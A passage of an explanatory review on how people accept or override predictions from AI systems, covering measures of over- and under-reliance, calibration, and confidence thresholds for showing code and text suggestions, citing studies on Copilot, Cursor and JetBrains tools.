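# When learned systems should show their predictions, and how users override the wrong ones

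## Predictions that a person can accept or reject: basic terms and measures

A learned interface is software in which a trained model predicts what the user wants or what is true, and the user acts on the prediction. For example, a code editor shows the next few lines of a function in grey, and the programmer presses a key to accept them or keeps typing. A program that reads chest X-rays marks one as likely showing pneumonia, and the radiologist signs a report with that diagnosis or writes a different one. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer. It might propose to delete a folder of old files, and the user approves the step or stops it.

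Users override a prediction when they reject it, replace it or undo its effects. The acceptance rate is the share of shown predictions that users accept. Some software shows a prediction only if its estimated chance of acceptance or benefit reaches a minimum, called the display threshold. The acceptance rate then excludes predictions that fell below the threshold.

### The four outcomes

A prediction is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. That leaves four possible outcomes.

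| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is right | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Prediction is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct override |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong predictions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole despite knowing enough to catch it. Under-reliance means rejecting correct predictions. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones, case by case.

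Reliance has to be judged case by case, because people with the same acceptance rate can make very different numbers of correct decisions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) considers ten yes-or-no decisions on which a system gives seven right recommendations and three wrong ones. A person who accepts only the seven right recommendations gets all ten decisions right. Another person who accepts all three wrong recommendations and four of the right ones gets only four decisions right. Both have an acceptance rate of 70%, the same as the system's accuracy. The paper also uses "over-reliance" in a looser sense, for an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy. In that sense neither person over-relies, although the second accepted every wrong recommendation.

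### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories that predates today's models. Parasuraman and Riley reviewed that research in 1997. They defined "use" as operators voluntarily switching automation on or off. They defined "misuse" as over-reliance, which can lead operators to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions, and "disuse" as neglect or underuse of automation. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who run it, and they thought it could promote both misuse and disuse.

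They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which they attributed to designers ignoring how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one reading out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off on 1% of normal readings. The operator then hears about ten false alarms for each real one. An operator who starts to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will miss the real fault when it comes.

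Trust seems the most obvious explanation for misuse and disuse. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined it as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is a behavior. Trust guides it, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, and a client may distrust a bank adviser but conclude that following the advice is still the best option.

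Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse; operators in paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers. Trust can be right on average and still be of little help, so Lee and See added two more measures. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether the person trusts particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole. If a programmer trusts a code model equally for routine tests and for encryption, that trust has low specificity, even if its overall level is about right.

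People's reports about themselves seem to predict their behaviour only moderately, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what they accept. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, and self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Lee and See report an older and more surprising result from a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

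### Calibrated confidence

A system's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often its answers are right. To check this at the 80% level, one collects all the answers marked 80% and counts how many are right. If 160 out of 200 are right, the system is calibrated at that level. If only 120 are right, its accuracy is 60%, and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Users can't always tell which answers to reject just because a system is calibrated. Suppose two systems are each right on 80 of 100 cases. The first gives every answer 80% confidence. The second gives 50 answers 96% confidence, of which 48 are right, and the other 50 answers 64% confidence, of which 32 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that a doctor working alone would get 80% of each of the second system's two groups right. With the first system, the doctor has no basis for choosing which answers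 to replace. With the second, the doctor can accept the 50 more confident answers and decide the other cases alone, which yields 48 + 40 = 88 right answers.

That is also better than the doctor could do by following a more accurate system that is right on 85 cases and gives every answer a confidence of 85%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives this result in general form from a mathematical model of a person receiving advice with confidence scores. A less accurate system can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply. The paper calls this property metacognitive sensitivity.

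### When overriding raises accuracy

A person is usually kept in charge to catch the system's mistakes. Whether this helps depends on how many correct predictions the person also rejects.

Consider a task with two options, such as a fake or a genuine review, so that rejecting a wrong prediction always produces the right answer. Let $a$ be the system's accuracy. Let $r_W$ be the share of wrong predictions that the person rejects, and $r_R$ the share of right predictions that the person rejects. Overriding gains $(1-a)\,r_W$ and loses $a\,r_R$, so

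$$\text{final accuracy} = a + (1-a)\,r_W - a\,r_R .$$

This is higher than $a$ only if the gain exceeds the loss, which means

$$\frac{r_W}{r_R} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

At 80% accuracy the right-hand side is 4, so the person must reject wrong predictions at more than four times the rate at which they reject correct ones. At 95% accuracy, they must reject wrong predictions at more than 19 times that rate.

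Suppose a system makes 100 predictions and 80 are right. One person rejects 4 of the right predictions (5%) and 8 of the wrong ones (40%). Dividing 40% by 5% gives a ratio of 8, and the person ends with 76 + 8 = 84 correct decisions. Another person rejects the same 8 wrong predictions but also rejects 10 right ones (12.5%). The ratio falls to 3.2, and this person ends with 70 + 8 = 78 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 from accepting everything. An equivalent and perhaps more intuitive test is whether more than half of a person's overrides reject wrong predictions. The share is 8 of 12 for the first person and 8 of 18 for the second.

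As systems become more accurate, users must be much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones for their overrides to help. If the person who reached 84% checks a 95% accurate system in the same way, they still catch 40% of errors, now 2 out of 5, and still discard 5% of right predictions, now almost 5 out of 95. Accuracy drops from 95% to about 92%, so a way of checking that helped with an earlier model can do harm once the model improves.

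Schoeffer and colleagues prove that if a person cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, overriding never raises expected accuracy above the system's own, provided the system is better than chance. With a 70% accurate system, someone who accepts 70% of recommendations at random can expect to be right 58% of the time. They also prove that anyone, however skilled, who accepts less than $2a-1$ of the recommendations from a system with accuracy $a$ will be less accurate than the system. For a 90% accurate system that share is 80%, so a person who overrides more than 20% of its recommendations is certain to do worse than the system alone.

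The condition assumes that there are only two options and that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. With more than two options, a person who rejects a wrong prediction must still find the right answer. If they find it half the time, the required ratio doubles, from 4 to 8 at 80% accuracy. If accepting a wrong prediction does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one, the required ratio at 95% accuracy falls from 19 to 1.9, and much caution that seems excessive becomes reasonable.

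The condition also assumes that a person can detect some of the errors. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) separates systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all the errors are random, the best policy is always to follow either the person or the system, whichever is more accurate overall.

### Measuring reliance

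Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used behavioural measures of it. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 a rate of over-reliance, but only 8 reported under-reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the system, and 8 reported how often people switched to its answer.

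The agreement rate, or agreement fraction, is the share of final decisions that match the system's. It is easy to compute, but it can be mistaken for a measure of reliance. If a reader and a system each get 80 of 100 two-option cases right, with unrelated errors, both are right on 64 cases and both are wrong on 4. They therefore agree on 68 cases before the reader sees any of the system's predictions, so that agreement can't be due to reliance.

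Experimenters can exclude coincidental agreement by asking for an answer first, then showing the advice, then allowing a revision. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the system's answer. This measure isolates the influence of the advice but does not show whether that influence was good.

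Schemmer and colleagues split the disagreements by who was right. Their measure has two parts:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{person wrong, advice right, person switches}}{\text{person wrong, advice right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{person right, advice wrong, person stays}}{\text{person right, advice wrong}}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1 and equal 1 when the person resolves every such disagreement correctly. In the example above, the reader and the system disagree on 32 cases, and each is right on 16 of them. Comparing two readers who respond differently to the advice shows what the older measures do not capture.

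| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the advice is right (of 16) | 12 | 8 |
| Switches when the advice is wrong (of 16) | 4 | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 84% | 84% |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 50% |
| Final accuracy | 88% | 80% |

Reader A gains eight points from the advice and Reader B gains nothing, yet their agreement rates and switch fractions are identical.

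Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw the system's verdict on each, and could then revise their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.59% without highlights and 38.87% with them. Relative self-reliance was 71.87% without highlights and 69.45% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average trust ratings were 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the difference in AI reliance.

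Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights did more than make people accept advice more often, since that would also have lowered self-reliance significantly. This conclusion seems too strong, because the uncertainty around the self-reliance figures is wide enough to include a fall of nine points, as large as the rise in AI reliance. The experiment does show that the two-part measure lets readers examine this question, which they could not do with a single accuracy figure.

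The measure requires the person to answer independently first. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real settings the person sees the recommendation together with the case and never records an independent answer. They add that people who do commit to an answer may then anchor on it. The two ratios also leave out every case where the person and the system start with the same wrong answer, though these cases matter a great deal to a patient.

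"Rate of over-reliance" can refer to different quantities. Reader A accepts 8 of the system's 20 wrong predictions, or 40%. In 4 of those cases the reader switched from a correct answer, and in the other 4 the reader had already made the same mistake. Counting only the cases where the reader was right at first gives 4 of 16, or 25%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the 4 switches by all 32 initial disagreements, which gives 12.5%. Comparing over-reliance across experiments therefore requires checking the denominator first.

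### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory is a branch of psychology that studies how people tell signals from noise. It separates a person's ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones from their general readiness to accept. *Beyond AI advice* (*Beyond AI advice* (2026)) applies it by treating acceptance of right advice as a hit and acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. With $H$ for the hit rate, $F$ for the false-alarm rate and $z$ for the function that turns a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, sensitivity is

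$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

A $d'$ of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong predictions at the same rate. In the earlier example of 100 predictions, the person who got 84 correct accepted 95% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones, so $d' = 1.64 - 0.25 = 1.39$. The person who got 78 correct accepted 87.5% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones, so $d'$ was 0.90.

Readiness to accept shows up in a second quantity, the criterion:

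$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same formulas for tests in which people check AI-assisted work. In these tests, a hit is an error that the person corrects, and a false alarm is a true statement that the person changes. Sensitivity is the same under either convention, but the criterion changes sign. The paper treats over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. It also warns against tests that score only the errors people catch, since someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

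The ratio $a/(1-a)$ also determines where the best criterion lies when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Under the theory's standard assumptions, a person with a $d'$ of 1.39 facing an 80% accurate system does best by rejecting about 38% of wrong predictions and 4.5% of right ones, close to what the person in the example did. With a 95% accurate system, the same person should override only about once in 160 predictions, which would raise the share of correct decisions by roughly 0.15 of a percentage point compared with accepting every prediction. A very low override rate is therefore not proof of inattention, because a person with good judgement may rarely override a system whose accuracy is high relative to their ability to spot its errors.

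Estimating sensitivity requires a reasonable number of wrong predictions, which take longer to collect when the system is accurate. If a test contains five errors and the person catches all of them, the hit rate is 100% and the formula gives infinity. The usual correction adds one half to the hits and one to the total, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or about 92%. The estimate is then finite but still imprecise, because it is based on only five errors.

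Measuring acceptance of right advice separately from overriding of wrong advice can change what we conclude from an experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often without explanations (40.0%) and with them (37.7%), and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most advice is right, a general increase in acceptance improves the overall score even if people get no better at spotting errors.

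### Predictions that are neither right nor wrong

All these measures need someone to mark each prediction as right or wrong and each response as acceptance or rejection. This works when a system predicts whether a review is fake, but much less well when it generates a page of text, because part of the text may be correct and the user may keep half and rewrite the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues note that, among the common descriptive measures, only the weight of advice extends to answers on a continuous scale. It is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first estimates 100, sees a prediction of 140 and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. There is no obvious equivalent for an essay or a plan.

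The evidence also covers a narrower range of systems than people use. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments relied on novices, and 7 simulated the AI system.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that the four-outcome grid assumes a fixed question with a knowable answer. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on wet ground and injures their head. Under the grid, this is a correct acceptance. But Benk and Sokol argue that the hiker's real difficulty was deciding what to ask: which path is shorter, which is safer, or whether to wait for the fog to clear.

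The objection does not undermine the measures where the question is settled, and Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration is useful there. The objection is stronger for agents. A user who approves an agent's proposal to delete a folder may be accepting an accurate prediction that the files are old. But archiving them may have been better, and the screen offered only "approve" and "stop".

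## When to show a suggestion that saves the user time

A suggestion takes up a user's time even when they reject it, because they have to notice it, read it and decide. Software that shows every prediction will therefore waste some of the time it is supposed to save. Showing only predictions above a confidence threshold limits this waste, and the best threshold depends on how much time a good suggestion saves and how much a bad one wastes.

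### Weighing help against interruption

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out this trade-off for LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment when a user read an email. Horvitz trained a classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, to estimate the probability $p$ that the user wanted this help. LookOut could act or do nothing, and the user either wanted the help or did not. Each of the four outcomes has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1, so the expected utilities are

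$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

$$EU(\text{do nothing}) = p\,u(\text{nothing, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{nothing, unwanted}).$$

Let $B$ be the benefit of acting when the user wants help, and $C$ the cost of acting when they don't. Each is the difference between two of the utilities. Acting and doing nothing are equally good at

$$p^* = \frac{C}{C+B},$$

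and acting is better at any higher probability. If $B$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.2, the threshold is 25%. If the user is concentrating on something else and an interruption costs 0.6, it rises to 50%. A user in a hurry loses more by having to open the calendar by hand, which raises $B$ and lowers the threshold.

LookOut could also ask whether the user wants help. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than a wanted one, so it suits the middle range of probabilities. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0.8 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.4 if the user wants help and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.9 if the user wants help and 0.95 if not. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants help is below 9%, ask if it is between 9% and 60%, and act without asking if it is above 60%.

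Parts of LookOut's design made wrong guesses less disruptive. If it could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, so the user started close to the right date. Horvitz also measured how long people read a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut used this pattern to delay its offer until the user was likely to be ready.

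### A threshold measured in seconds

*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) applied the same reasoning to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that shows suggested code in grey when the programmer pauses. It measured benefits and drawbacks in time instead of utility.

Suppose that writing a piece of code by hand takes $W$ seconds. If Copilot shows a suggestion, the programmer may wait $L$ seconds for it to appear and then spends $V$ seconds verifying it. With probability $p$ they accept it and spend $E$ seconds editing it. Otherwise they reject it and write the code by hand after all. The expected time with the suggestion is

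$$V + L + pE + (1-p)W.$$

The suggestion saves time if this is less than $W$, which means $p(W-E) > V+L$. Copilot should therefore show nothing if the chance of acceptance is below

$$p^* = \frac{V+L}{W-E} = \frac{\text{verification time} + \text{latency}}{\text{writing time after rejection} - \text{editing time after acceptance}}.$$

Suppose verification takes 3 seconds, latency is 1 second, writing takes 20 seconds and editing takes 5. The threshold is 4/15, or about 27%. At a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected time is 3 + 1 + 2 + 12 = 18 seconds, which saves 2 seconds. At 10%, it is 22.5 seconds, so the suggestion wastes 2.5 seconds on average. This is equivalent to Horvitz's formula, since a rejected suggestion wastes 4 seconds and an accepted one saves 11, which gives a threshold of 4/(4 + 11).

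The threshold depends on how long the suggestion takes to read and how long it would take to type. If a fragment would take 2 seconds to type, takes 1 second to read and needs no editing, it should be shown only if the programmer has at least a 50% chance of accepting it. If it takes longer to read than to type, it isn't worth showing even if the programmer is certain to accept it. This may explain why many of the suggestions that Mozannar and colleagues' model rated least likely to be accepted were single punctuation marks or the ends of words that the programmer was already typing, such as "agonal()" to complete "diagonal()".

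The derivation assumes that the programmer either accepts or rejects, which seems safe, since programmers browsed alternatives for fewer than 1% of suggestions. It also assumes that editing an accepted suggestion takes less time than writing the code after a rejection. The weakest assumption is that a rejected suggestion has no effect on what the programmer writes next. The threshold in the example falls from 27% to 15% if reading the rejected suggestion gives them an idea that saves 2 seconds, and rises to 35% if it misleads them and adds 2 seconds. Latency matters only if the programmer waits for the suggestion, and if they keep typing instead, the threshold is 20%.

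The rule also accounts only for the programmer's time, so it would work poorly for medical diagnosis, where accepting a wrong prediction can harm someone else.

### The two-stage filter

The formula is hard to apply directly because it needs times that nobody can predict well for a particular suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues' best model explained only 13% of the variation in verification time. They therefore estimated only the chance that a programmer would accept a suggestion, and chose thresholds so that programmers would have rejected at least a set share, such as 95%, of the hidden suggestions.

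Their filter has two stages, because generating a suggestion only to hide it wastes computing power. A first model estimates the chance of acceptance from the code and the session. For example, someone who has rejected the last 30 suggestions will probably reject the next. If this estimate is decisive, the software relies on it alone, and doesn't generate the suggestion when the chance is low. Otherwise, it generates the suggestion, and a second model estimates the chance again using features such as the suggestion's length and Copilot's confidence in it. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the second model scores the accepted one higher about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for a model without information about the suggestion.

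Mozannar and colleagues tested the filter retrospectively on two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who had seen 168,807 suggestions while writing Python. They calculated which suggestions the filter would have hidden and checked what the programmers had done with them. One version would have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 94.7%, and would have avoided generating 12.9%. Another version, which always generated the suggestion first, would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

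Those percentages look less impressive given that programmers rejected 77.5% of all suggestions in the test data, so hiding suggestions at random would have been right 77.5% of the time. The table gives the results per 100 suggestions, along with the time saved if every suggestion had the same timings as the worked example.

| Per 100 suggestions | Two-stage version | Version that always generates |
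|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 25.3 | 52.9 |
| Hidden that programmers had rejected | 24.0 | 48.3 |
| Hidden that programmers had accepted | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Share of all accepted suggestions lost | 6% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate of the rest (22.5% before) | 28% | 38% |
| Net time saved at the example's costs | 81 seconds | 143 seconds |

With these values, the second version saves more time even though it loses a fifth of the suggestions that programmers had accepted, because it hides so many that they had rejected. Mozannar and colleagues put its acceptance rate at 45.6% and expected that to be an overestimate. It does seem too high, because their formula treats the 4.6 lost suggestions as 4.6% of accepted suggestions rather than of all suggestions.

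A retrospective test can't show how programmers would respond to seeing fewer suggestions. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) report a live experiment at JetBrains, which makes programming software, with about 3,500 users of the language Kotlin. Their first-stage model blocked around 20% of the requests that reached it, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. The researchers think users changed how they worked, which created more occasions for a suggestion.

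Whether a suggestion is welcome may also depend on what the user is doing at the time. In a separate study, Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to review their sessions and label what they had been doing at each suggestion, using 12 categories. Adding these labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. A product would probably gain less, because it would have to infer the programmer's state from signs such as typing speed. The participants also labelled their sessions afterwards, so some labels may reflect what they did after seeing the suggestion.

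### Training the threshold into the model

Copilot already had a simpler filter in 2022. Parth Thakkar examined the source code of its editor extension and described the results in *copilot internals*. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025), Thakkar found a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the model's score was below 15%. Thakkar could not tell what the score measured, but Jackson and colleagues guess that it was the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

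Jackson and colleagues work on Cursor, a code editor whose Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit. They wanted the model itself to learn when to suggest nothing, so they used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. In their simplified account, the model receives 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

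$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The expected reward is positive only if $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will make a suggestion only above that threshold. For any other threshold $t$, the reward is $1-t$ for acceptance and $-t$ for rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size.

The method needs fresh data because each update changes which suggestions users see, so responses to the old model's suggestions no longer reliably predict responses to the new model's. Cursor therefore releases updated models to users throughout the day, and each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The feature handles more than 400 million requests a day.

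Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, a user who previously accepted 30 of 100 suggestions would now accept about 30 of 79, and would reject 49 instead of 70. That would be an improvement, but Cursor doesn't report a margin of error or how long programmers took to finish their work.

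Under the time-based rule, if a suggestion takes 4 seconds to wait for and read, a 15% threshold is right when accepting it saves about 27 seconds of writing, after allowing for editing, and a 25% threshold when it saves 16 seconds. Neither threshold can be right for every suggestion, which is a good reason for Cursor to include size in the reward.

### Thresholds for ordinary text

Autocomplete for messages involves much smaller costs. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, asked whether reinforcement learning could improve on the usual fixed confidence threshold. Their reward measures time saved in units of one typed letter. Each suggestion costs a fixed amount for moving the eyes (0.115) and an amount per letter for reading (0.077). For a suggestion of $n$ letters that the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward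 is $pn - 0.077n - 0.115$, so showing it pays if

$$p > 0.077 + \frac{0.115}{n}.$$

The threshold is about 13% for two letters and 9% for ten.

Reinforcement learning might do better than a fixed threshold because it can consider what will happen next. After the letters "th", the user may be typing "this" or "they", and the next letter will distinguish them. Chitnis and colleagues showed mathematically that waiting can be better than guessing, but only if reading is slow enough. For this pair of words, reading a letter would have to take at least 29% as long as typing one, far above the 7.7% they assumed. In simulations with an ideal user who never mistypes and accepts every correct suggestion, they found no evidence that reinforcement learning made typing faster than a fixed threshold did.

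They then timed nine people at a keyboard. Looking at a suggestion took about 10 milliseconds if it matched what the person wanted to type and 50 if it did not, whatever its length. If a letter takes about half a second to type, as they assumed in the reward, a five-letter suggestion with a 3% chance of being right would save time on average. Few people would want a system whose suggestions were almost always wrong, and Chitnis and colleagues conclude that future work should aim at satisfaction and convenience as well as speed. They cite a 2016 study by Quinn and Zhai, who found that people often preferred suggestions even when these slowed their typing.

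### Timing and repetition

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) reports experiments that randomly assigned VS Code users to different versions of the editor. In one version, a suggestion that the programmer had ignored could reappear in a different visual form after the cursor moved. Preventing this reduced explicit dismissals by 22.4%, with no significant change in the number of suggestions accepted. Both groups used the same model, so the improvement came entirely from not repeating ignored suggestions.

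The effect of short delays is less clear. Copilot waits 200 milliseconds before showing a suggestion it has already stored, to avoid interrupting someone who is still typing. When the teams at Microsoft removed the delay, dismissals rose by 14.4%, with a margin of error of 25.9 percentage points. They kept the delay, although the experiment was too imprecise to show whether it helps.

A system can also wait for a natural break in the work. ProAIDE, the assistant in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), offers some of its suggestions after a developer commits changes, which saves a finished unit of work to the project's history. LookOut similarly waited while the user read an email, but a commit is a clearer signal that the person is ready.

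### Why acceptance is a poor target

All these filters treat acceptance as a sign that a suggestion was useful. That works reasonably well for deciding whether to show a suggestion, but acceptance can be a misleading measure for choosing between suggestions or evaluating the software.

The first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole suggestion, so maximising acceptance favours fragments. In the worked example, a full suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance saves 2 seconds on average. A fragment with a 95% chance of acceptance would rank higher by acceptance, but if it takes half a second to read and replaces 1 second of typing, it saves less than half a second on average.

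Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 164 Python problems with known solutions. They cut each correct solution off at every possible point and used a model that predicts acceptance to choose among the resulting pieces. When they also gave the model the solution's opening lines as context, the piece it scored highest ended within the first fifth of the remaining code in more than 60 problems. In at least 40 problems, the highest-scoring piece was a single token (a word or part of a word). Some of this bias toward short suggestions may come from the training data, since the model had learned only from suggestions that Copilot showed, and many of those may have been short.

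Live experiments suggest a similar problem. De Moor and colleagues measured both the acceptance rate and the share of all typed code that came from completion. The Microsoft teams counted how many accepted characters were still there after 30 seconds.

| Change tested | Acceptance | Amount of code |
|---|---|---|
| JetBrains filter, Java | Rate up 46.5% | Share from completion down 9.6%* |
| JetBrains filter, Python | Rate up 32.9% | Share from completion down 14.0%* |
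| JetBrains filter, Kotlin | Rate up 47.6% | Share from completion down 13.9%* |
| Microsoft, one model in place of two | Number up 2.9%* | Characters kept down 13.3% |

*Not statistically significant.

The JetBrains groups were small, with 62 to 151 users each, so none of the three falls is conclusive alone. But all three results are in the same direction, as expected from a filter that hides some useful suggestions. The filter would have looked like a large success if judged only by the acceptance rate.

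The number of characters programmers kept had also fallen in an earlier version, and the Microsoft teams suspected that programmers were accepting promising but incomplete suggestions and then rewriting them. They added training examples with longer completions and a check that penalised incomplete suggestions, such as a test without its assertion (the line that states the expected result). The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters. Programmers still kept significantly less code with several later versions, so short suggestions were probably not the only cause. The released version also changed how the editor displays suggestions, and the 3.3% fall in characters kept was not significant.

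Acceptance also depends on circumstances unrelated to code quality. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) includes the time of day among its predictors, because earlier studies suggested that developers accept more suggestions outside working hours. A system using this predictor could show a suggestion in the evening that it would withhold in the morning.

People also accept code that is wrong. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, studied 55 students in an introductory Java course who had an hour to solve one problem with Clover, a completion tool built for the study. As an attention check, Clover sometimes inserted a suggestion that did not fit the student's goal, such as decreasing a counter that should have increased. Students failed the check if they accepted the suggestion. Those who accepted suggestions more often with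 the tab key tended to fail more checks (a correlation of 0.73), but how often they accepted suggestions was only weakly related to how many tests their final program passed (−0.10).

Hutchison and colleagues read the first correlation as a possible sign of less reflective engagement. This evidence is weaker than it looks because students fail a check by accepting a planted suggestion, so failed checks are themselves acceptances. The students could differ only in their criterion, meaning their general readiness to accept, and not in their sensitivity. Comparing how often each student accepts planted and ordinary suggestions would help separate criterion from sensitivity. The time students spent on a suggestion before acting has less definitional overlap with acceptance, and its correlation with failed checks was much weaker (−0.26).

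The acceptance rate in the study also depends on what counts as acceptance. On average, students pressed tab on about 35 of 73 suggestions, or 48%, but they immediately edited or deleted about half of these. Counting only the suggestions they left alone lowers the rate to 23%.

### Measuring productivity directly

Acceptance became a popular measure partly because programmers with higher acceptance rates report feeling more productive. De Moor and colleagues warn that such feelings can be wrong. They cite a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues in which experienced developers using AI tools from early that year believed they were about 20% faster but were about 20% slower. Other measures can help. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes running the suggested code and having a separate language model score its quality, relevance and helpfulness. But these measures evaluate the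 code, so they don't show whether the programmer finished sooner.

Trials of Copilot have given mixed results. Mozannar and colleagues mention a GitHub study in which 95 programmers wrote a web server and Copilot roughly halved the time needed. They also mention a study of 24 people that found no significant time saving, although the participants preferred having Copilot. Neither study tested when suggestions should appear.

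*How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (Guglielmi, Arnoudova and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned experiment. At least 32 developers, half of them novices, would each extend two existing programs, one with automatic suggestions and one without. They could ask Copilot for help in both cases. The researchers would measure the share of the task completed per unit of time, how productive the developers felt, and changes in heart rate as a sign of frustration. They expect automatic suggestions to help novices and hinder experts. If they are right, it would be a mistake to use the same threshold for showing suggestions to all users.

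Even this design only compares suggestions with no suggestions. To test a display rule, researchers could randomly assign programmers to thresholds of, say, 15%, 25% and 35%, and measure the time they take to produce working code, including later repairs. They could also withhold a small random share of the suggestions that clear the threshold, to measure how long programmers take to write the same kind of code unaided. Ordinary usage records can't show this, because they contain writing times only for suggestions that programmers rejected or never saw, which are likely to differ from the ones they would have accepted.

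## When to withhold advice from a person making a decision

A wrong diagnosis on a doctor's screen may mislead a doctor who would have been right alone. Selective prediction is meant to prevent this by withholding the system's prediction on some cases. The person still makes every decision, unlike in systems where the model decides some cases alone and the person decides the rest.

### Coverage and errors

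The simplest policy is to show a prediction only if its score, usually the model's confidence, is above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces coverage, the share of cases on which the system shows a prediction. Raising it also reduces the share of shown predictions that are wrong, if the score is informative.

Suppose a calibrated model makes 100 predictions: 50 with 96% confidence, 30 with 80% and 20 with 55%.

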